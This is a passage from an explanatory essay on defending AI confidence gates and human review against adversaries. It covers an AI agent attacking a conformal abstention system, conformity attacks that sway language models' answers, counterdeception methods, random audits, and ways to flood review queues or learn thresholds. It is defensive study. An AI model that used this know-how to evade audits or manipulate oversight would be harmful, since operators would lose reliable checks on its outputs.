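Robust conformal prediction still assumes that the original cases are ordinary. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops this assumption for language models. The system it describes is a confidence gate that chooses among 1,000 possible thresholds. After each question, it uses a thumbs up or down to adjust how likely it is to choose each threshold. An opponent may choose every question after studying all the earlier decisions.

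The system aims to keep the error rate among answered questions at or below a target. Over *T* questions, the guarantee allows an excess, and the main part of it per question asked is

4 × √(ln(1,000) / T)

After 15,000 questions, the allowed excess is still about 0.09. If the system answers only half the questions, the allowed excess doubles among those it answers, so the formal guarantee means little until the system has handled far more questions.

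In practice it did better. Lee and colleagues had one AI agent attack a system that used GPT-5.4, now an older model, and had a target error rate of 20%. The attacker first asked only hard questions, and the system often abstained in response. The attacker then mixed in easy questions on which the model was underconfident and hard ones on which it was overconfident, but the error rate stayed under the target.

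The opening phase would have suited an opponent who wanted refusals. The guarantee covers only wrong answers, so the system can meet its target while refusing most of what honest users ask. The system also relies on users to report errors, so a group that marks right answers as wrong could push it towards abstaining.

### Attacks that no certificate here covers

The image certificates limit how far a score can move when an attacker makes a small change to an honest input. They don't cover a decoy gun or a forged invoice, because the camera or scanner accurately records a fake object and the resulting image isn't an altered version of an honest one.

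These bounds also work poorly for text, because one added sentence can change a model's answer. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested language models by showing them peers that agreed on a wrong answer. Their prediction sets then omitted the right answer more often. The Qwen model changed 76% of its answers and the Gemma model changed 16%, although they had started with similar confidence. A model's confidence before an attack was therefore a poor guide to how well it would resist.

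The guarantee doesn't cover changes larger than the budget, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it. The certificates also hold only if nobody has tampered with the calibration data, the software that calculates the score or the screen that shows it. An operator who reads "certified" in a supplier's brochure should ask for the budget in terms of the changes an attacker would make, such as brightness levels per pixel, and for the share of ordinary cases that the certificate covers.

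A certificate can protect a score that is already wrong. In the targeting example, smoothing might make the decoys' scores harder to shift by altering pixels, but the decoys could still score above 90% and reach the officer as likely guns.

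## Cross-checking the signal and setting rules for acting on it

To tell the decoys from real guns, the officer needs evidence from outside the system and a way to weigh it that accounts for an opponent who may be trying to deceive. Counterdeception, the practice of detecting a deception and then limiting or exploiting it, offers several methods, most of them from military intelligence.

### Deception as one hypothesis among several

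Heuer (1981) explains in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that being more suspicious often fails because it does not help an analyst identify which evidence is false. An analyst who trusts all the evidence less has to rely more on existing beliefs, and tends to dismiss reports that contradict them. If the deceiver is reinforcing those beliefs, the dismissed reports are the true ones.

Suspicious people also see deception where there is none. Once analysts assume that someone is deceiving them, they can make almost any evidence fit that assumption. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's plan to visit Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat went, and the two countries later made peace.

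Heuer's alternative is to list deception alongside the other explanations and test them all against the same evidence. He describes an eight-step version of this method in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He warns against rejecting the deception hypothesis just because nothing supports it, since a good deception leaves little evidence. He advises analysts to keep it until they have disproved it, or at least until they have searched systematically and found no evidence for it.

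For each piece of evidence, the analyst asks how easily an opponent could fake or hide it. Nightly visits by supply trucks to a gun are hard to fake, so they deserve more weight than a high confidence score that a good decoy could produce.

Missing evidence also matters, but people are bad at noticing it. Heuer describes an experiment in which people assessed a diagram of the ways a system could fail. Those given an incomplete diagram missed obvious gaps, and their judgments suffered. Writing down what each hypothesis predicts before looking at the evidence makes gaps easier to see.

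R. V. Jones, the wartime scientific intelligence officer, recommended watching an opponent through as many channels and in as much detail as possible, so that a false signal would not fully match a real one. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at the CIA, Jones also said he had come to treat Britain's weapons experts as one more source. Its chemical warfare experts had dismissed reports of German nerve gas, probably because the materials were new to them. An overseer can likewise treat a confidence score as one more source, since the case may be new to the system that produced the score.

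*Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) draws another test from Jones's work, which is to check whether a measurement varies too little, because a deceiver may get only its average right. Scores on genuine invoices, for example, should be spread over a wide range, but a forger who stops adjusting each document as soon as it clears a 95% threshold will leave a cluster of scores just above 95%.

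Agreement between sources is reassuring only if one opponent can't reach them all. If three sources are each wrong one time in five and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together only 0.8% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that one opponent controls all three and makes them give the same wrong answer, the figure rises to about 11%. Adding more sources that the same opponent can reach will not bring it below 10%. A separate verifier model counts as such a source if the opponent can query it too.

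### The water message before Midway

In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers were reading Japanese messages about an attack on a place the Japanese called "AF". They wanted to confirm that this was Midway, an American-held island in the Pacific, so the island's defenders sent Hawaii an uncoded radio message saying they were short of water. The Japanese intercepted it and reported that AF was short of water. On 4 June the American fleet, waiting near the island, surprised the Japanese and sank four of their aircraft carriers.

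The test was good because the two hypotheses predicted different results. A report about water was likely if AF was Midway, but would have been an extraordinary coincidence if AF was somewhere else, because the Americans had made up the shortage. The Japanese also had no reason to send a false reply, because they didn't know that anyone was reading their messages, whereas an opponent who expects a test can fake the result.

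An operator can test a confidence signal in a similar way by taking a case with a known wrong answer and submitting it the same way as real cases. If the case scored 40% in the laboratory but shows 97% on the reviewer's screen, something between the model and the screen has changed the score. This test can reveal interference that affects every case, but it won't reveal a forger who changes the scores only on forged invoices, because the test cases' scores will arrive unchanged.

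The operator can use the same trick to check whether two sources are independent. The operator can put a harmless false detail where only one source should find it, then see whether the other repeats it.

### A table for a suspiciously confident report

In the targeting example, 18 real guns and 30 decoys scored above 90%. Suppose the system also gave one farm machine a high score, so that 49 finds reach the officer. The first row of the table shows these starting numbers. The hypothetical percentages show how often the officer would see each piece of evidence if the object were a gun, a decoy or a farm machine.

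| Evidence | Real gun | Decoy | Farm machine | Could the enemy fake it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score above 90% | 18 finds | 30 finds | 1 find | Yes, with a good decoy |
| A second image model also reports a gun | 95% | 90% | 20% | Yes, the same decoy can fool both models |
| A heat sensor shows a warm barrel | 60% | 40% | 10% | Yes, with a heater |
| No supply vehicles came for three nights | 10% | 70% | 90% | No, because a working gun needs shells |

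Multiplying down each column gives about 1.0 for a gun, 7.6 for a decoy and 0.02 for a farm machine. The chance that the object is a gun is therefore 1.0 out of 8.6, or 12%. (The multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know what the object is.)

The second model and the heat sensor raise the chance that the object is a gun from 37% to 49%, although the enemy could easily fake both signals. The missing supply vehicles then lower it to 12%. An officer who left out the decoy column but used the same evidence and arithmetic would be 98% certain that the object was a gun.

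Heuer's basic method uses pluses and minuses instead of percentages, and the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Stech and Elsässer argue that this can make analysts easier to deceive, because it doesn't force them to ask how often they would see the evidence if the hypothesis were false. In their example, the evidence suggesting a secret nuclear programme is a gas that engineers also use to find leaks in pipelines. Heuer's chapter suggests using probabilities only as an optional refinement.

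Stech and Elsässer applied both versions to what the Japanese knew before Midway. With simple yes-or-no entries, the evidence barely separated the hypotheses. Nine items supported the Japanese expectation that the Americans would be surprised and then respond, and nine opposed it. Ten supported an American ambush and seven opposed it. The false water message, which the Americans had planted, counted in favour of the Japanese expectation and carried the same weight as genuine evidence.

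With probabilities included, the calculated chance of an ambush rose from 9% to 98%. But Stech and Elsässer chose the evidence and the probabilities 62 years later, knowing there had been an ambush. The calculation therefore shows how such a table could have helped the Japanese, but not that it would have.

### Does the method improve judgment?

Intelligence agencies have taught the analysis of competing hypotheses for decades, but experiments give it little support. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports one early exception. In 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared the method with less formal ones and found a significant advantage.

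*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a more recent test with 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom were randomly assigned to half a day's training in the method. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence and each tribe's share of the population. The most likely tribe had a 46% probability of being correct.

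| | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Listed all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The trained analysts were more thorough but no more accurate. The method does not tell analysts to consider how common each possibility is, and most of the trained group ignored the population shares. Only five of them followed the instruction to count just the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment may not show how well the method works when analysts follow every step.

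Earlier experiments were smaller. Dhami and colleagues describe one with 24 people, in which the method reduced the tendency to favour an initial hypothesis, but only among people with no experience as analysts. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested 227 people with evidence that varied in reliability. People who used the method gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those from people who did not.

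According to Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, Otzipka (2025) found that people who used the method to judge guilt became more confident but no more accurate. An overseer who uses it to check a confidence signal could therefore become overconfident even without an adversary's interference. The same page reports a 2024 experiment in which the standard ACH table, with hypotheses across the top, did not reduce bias, but swapping the rows and columns did.

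None of these results settles whether the method helps against deception. In the 2019 test, the captive had taken a truth serum, so the analysts knew that the evidence was accurate. They had no use for the most important step in the decoy example, which is adding a hypothesis that the enemy is faking the evidence. Filling in the table is not a reason to feel more certain, but it seems sensible to include the hypothesis of faked evidence, to ask what an opponent could fake, and to use probabilities that start from how common each possibility is.

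### Why more vigilance brings more false alarms

The overseer also has to decide how much evidence of tampering is enough to act on. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, partly because the remedies create problems of their own. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. After enough false alarms, people respond less, which undoes some of the benefit. Betts concluded that better procedures would bring only modest gains and that governments had to be ready to survive some failures.

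One reply to Betts is that watchers have given too little weight to direct signs of attack. Heuer discusses Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war. Before each attack, analysts and leaders discounted specific signs of it because of what they already believed about the enemy. Ben-Zvi therefore argued that such signs should count for more. Heuer thinks this may be good advice, but notes that Ben-Zvi did not consider cases where leaders rightly ignored alarming signs. A study of only the attacks that happened can't show how many false alarms the advice would cause.

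Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, objects to treating every warning as either a success or a failure. A warning that leaves people better prepared for a crisis may be partly successful even if it doesn't prevent it. This suggests that responses can be partial too. In signal detection theory, halving the harm from a false alarm halves the strength of the evidence required to raise an alarm. An operator whose first response is to check some more cases can therefore use a more sensitive alarm than one who has to shut the system down.

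Better evidence also helps. Betts's trade-off applies to a given amount of evidence, and collecting more can reduce both kinds of error.

### Auditing what the gate accepts

Random audits measure all of these effects. In the thousand-case example, the gate accepts 850 answers a day, 20 of them wrong. When an attacker reversed part of the ranking, the number of wrong answers accepted rose to 88. The attack also caused the gate to defer 68 right answers that it would otherwise have accepted, so the total number of deferrals stayed at 150 and an alarm based on that total would not have gone off.

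The reviewers would have found fewer errors in their queue, but an improvement in the model would have had the same effect. Somebody has to look at the accepted answers to tell manipulation from improvement.

Suppose that reviewers check 40 randomly chosen accepted answers every day and raise an alarm if at least four are wrong. If a share *p* of the accepted answers is wrong, the chance of an alarm is approximately

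1 − Σ C(40, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(40 − k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2 and 3

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of 40. On a normal day, *p* is 20/850, or 2.4%, and the chance of a false alarm is about 1.4%. With the reversed gate, *p* is 88/850, or 10.4%, and the chance of an alarm is about 61%.

| Answers audited each day | Errors needed for an alarm | False alarms on normal days | Days on which the audit detects the reversed gate |
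|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 6.8% | 80% |
| 40 | 4 | 1.4% | 61% |
| 40 | 5 | 0.2% | 40% |
| 80 | 6 | 1.2% | 85% |

The three rows with 40 audited answers show Betts's trade-off, since each gain in detection brings more false alarms. Auditing 80 answers with an alarm at six errors gives better detection and fewer false alarms than the four-error rule, but it doubles the work.

With the four-error rule, a false alarm occurs about once in 70 days. The reversed gate goes undetected for three days in a row about 6% of the time. On average the alarm comes on the second day, after about 110 extra errors have passed, so the audit only limits the damage.

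The main drawback is the time audits take from reviewers. Auditing 40 answers a day cuts their spare capacity from 50 cases to 10, so an adversary needs far fewer cases to flood the queue.

The audit is also poor at detecting small attacks. If an opponent gets 20 extra errors a day accepted, the four-error rule raises an alarm on only about 11% of days. Pooling ten days of results makes such an attack easier to see, because 400 audited answers would contain about 18 errors instead of the usual 9. An opponent who needs just one forged invoice accepted will hardly affect these totals.

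These calculations assume that the auditors find every error. If they miss one in five, the four-error rule detects the reversed gate on only about 43% of days. The auditors should therefore judge each case before they see its score. Software should choose the cases at random after the gate has accepted them, so that nobody can predict which ones the auditors will check.

The detection rates are arithmetic, not the results of a trial against a real opponent.

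### What to do when the alarm goes off

The first response to an alarm can take little work. The reviewers could check another 80 accepted answers the same day and treat the alarm as confirmed if at least six are wrong. According to the table, this would rule out about 99% of false alarms and confirm about 85% of alarms caused by the reversed gate. Since false alarms are rare, the extra work would seldom be wasted.

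After a confirmed alarm, the company should stop accepting answers based on the score and reopen recent cases. The alarm day and the two days before it cover about 94% of attacks as strong as the reversed gate. Rechecking the 2,550 answers accepted over those three days would take the whole review team nearly 13 days, so the reviewers should start with the cases where an error would do the most harm.

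People who haven't seen the original answers should do this work if possible. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received invented feedback on their performance. Even after the researchers explained that the feedback was false, they kept the impressions it had given them. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that a 97% confidence score was false may still think the answer is probably right.

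An outside expert can help confirm or reject a suspicion. In December 1943 American commanders worried that Britain's evidence about the V-1, a German flying bomb, might be a deception meant to disrupt preparations for the Normandy landings. They agreed to help Britain only if someone of their choice could examine all the details. They sent the mathematician H. P. Robertson, who was convinced within an hour that the evidence was genuine. Jones had resented the demand but later judged that it had been very useful. A company that suspects its own software supplier could give an outsider access to the original documents and scores, not just the supplier's summary.

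### Review that high confidence can't remove

In the daily audit, a person checks each accepted answer with 4.7% probability, however high its score. If a forger submits 20 false invoices, an auditor has a 62% chance of seeing at least one. But a forger who submits a single large invoice has a 95% chance of escaping the audit.

Some cases, such as the first payment to a new bank account, therefore need a human check every time. German radiologists found cancers in examinations that software had tagged "normal", which is evidence that compulsory review catches ordinary errors, though nobody was attacking the software.

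Mandatory review can become a formality, so operators should hide the confidence score until the reviewer has decided and occasionally add cases with known errors.

Review should also increase with the stakes. If a review costs $30 and a wrong payment loses the full amount, checking an accepted invoice pays for itself when

chance of an error × amount > $30

The break-even amount is about $1,275 at the normal error rate of 2.4% among accepted answers, and about $290 with the reversed gate. Both figures assume that small and large invoices are equally likely to be wrong. They may not be, because in Axelrod's timing model a patient opponent saves a trick for high stakes. The limit should therefore be lower than the break-even amount calculated from the average error rate.

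A forger can get around a limit of $1,275 by splitting a $14,000 bill into a dozen smaller ones. The company can apply the limit to the total it pays each recipient in a month, but a forger with several companies can get around that too. Where a model estimates the stakes, such as how serious a security alert is, an opponent may also be able to lower the estimate. The case for this rule comes from reasoning and models, and tests against real opponents are hard to find.

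### Thresholds that an opponent can't learn

A forger who can see scores and decisions can find a fixed threshold in a few attempts. A company could instead draw a new threshold at random for each case, for example uniformly between 91% and 99%. A forger who raises a score to 96% would then succeed only about 63% of the time, and would have to reach 99% to be sure of success.

This is unlikely to help against an attacker who can push scores close to 100%, as some of the attacks on image models did. It also fails if the forger can submit the same invoice repeatedly, since two attempts with a 63% chance of success each give an 86% chance that at least one succeeds. The company therefore has to recognise repeated or nearly identical documents and keep the threshold the same for all of them.

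The random threshold also leads to some worse decisions for honest users. If an accepted error counts as a loss of 1 and a deferral as a loss of 0.05, the best fixed threshold is 95%. Accepting an honest answer with a score of 93% has an expected loss of 0.07, so deferring it is better, but the random threshold accepts such answers a quarter of the time. The added loss is small, but two people with the same score may receive different treatment, which is hard to defend in decisions about loans or medical care.

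Lee and colleagues ran the closest test. Their gate chose its thresholds at random and met its error target under attack, but it also learned from feedback, so the test doesn't show how much the randomness contributed.

### A fixed plan for a flood

A company also needs a written plan for an overloaded queue. In the thousand-case example, the plan could take effect at 185 deferrals a day, which would rarely happen by chance.

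The plan should keep the random audit running during a flood. If the company cancelled it, an opponent could flood the queue to stop the audit and get wrong answers accepted while nobody is checking. The audit takes 40 of the 200 daily reviews, which leaves 160 for the queue, so in a flood of 400 deferrals, 240 cases have to wait instead of 200. The company can avoid the extra delay by employing enough reviewers for 240 cases a day, although they would have little to do on some normal days.

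The plan should also say who may change the threshold. Nobody should be able to lower it during a flood without a second person's approval, since the operator's staff may benefit from the change. The plan should not name any type of case that will pass unread, because an opponent who learned of the exception would use it.

Canale's simulated company, where fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, is the closest thing to a test of such a plan. An opponent who benefits from delay will still gain something under any plan that makes cases wait. The company can reduce that gain by limiting how long urgent cases can wait and arranging in advance for other staff to read them.
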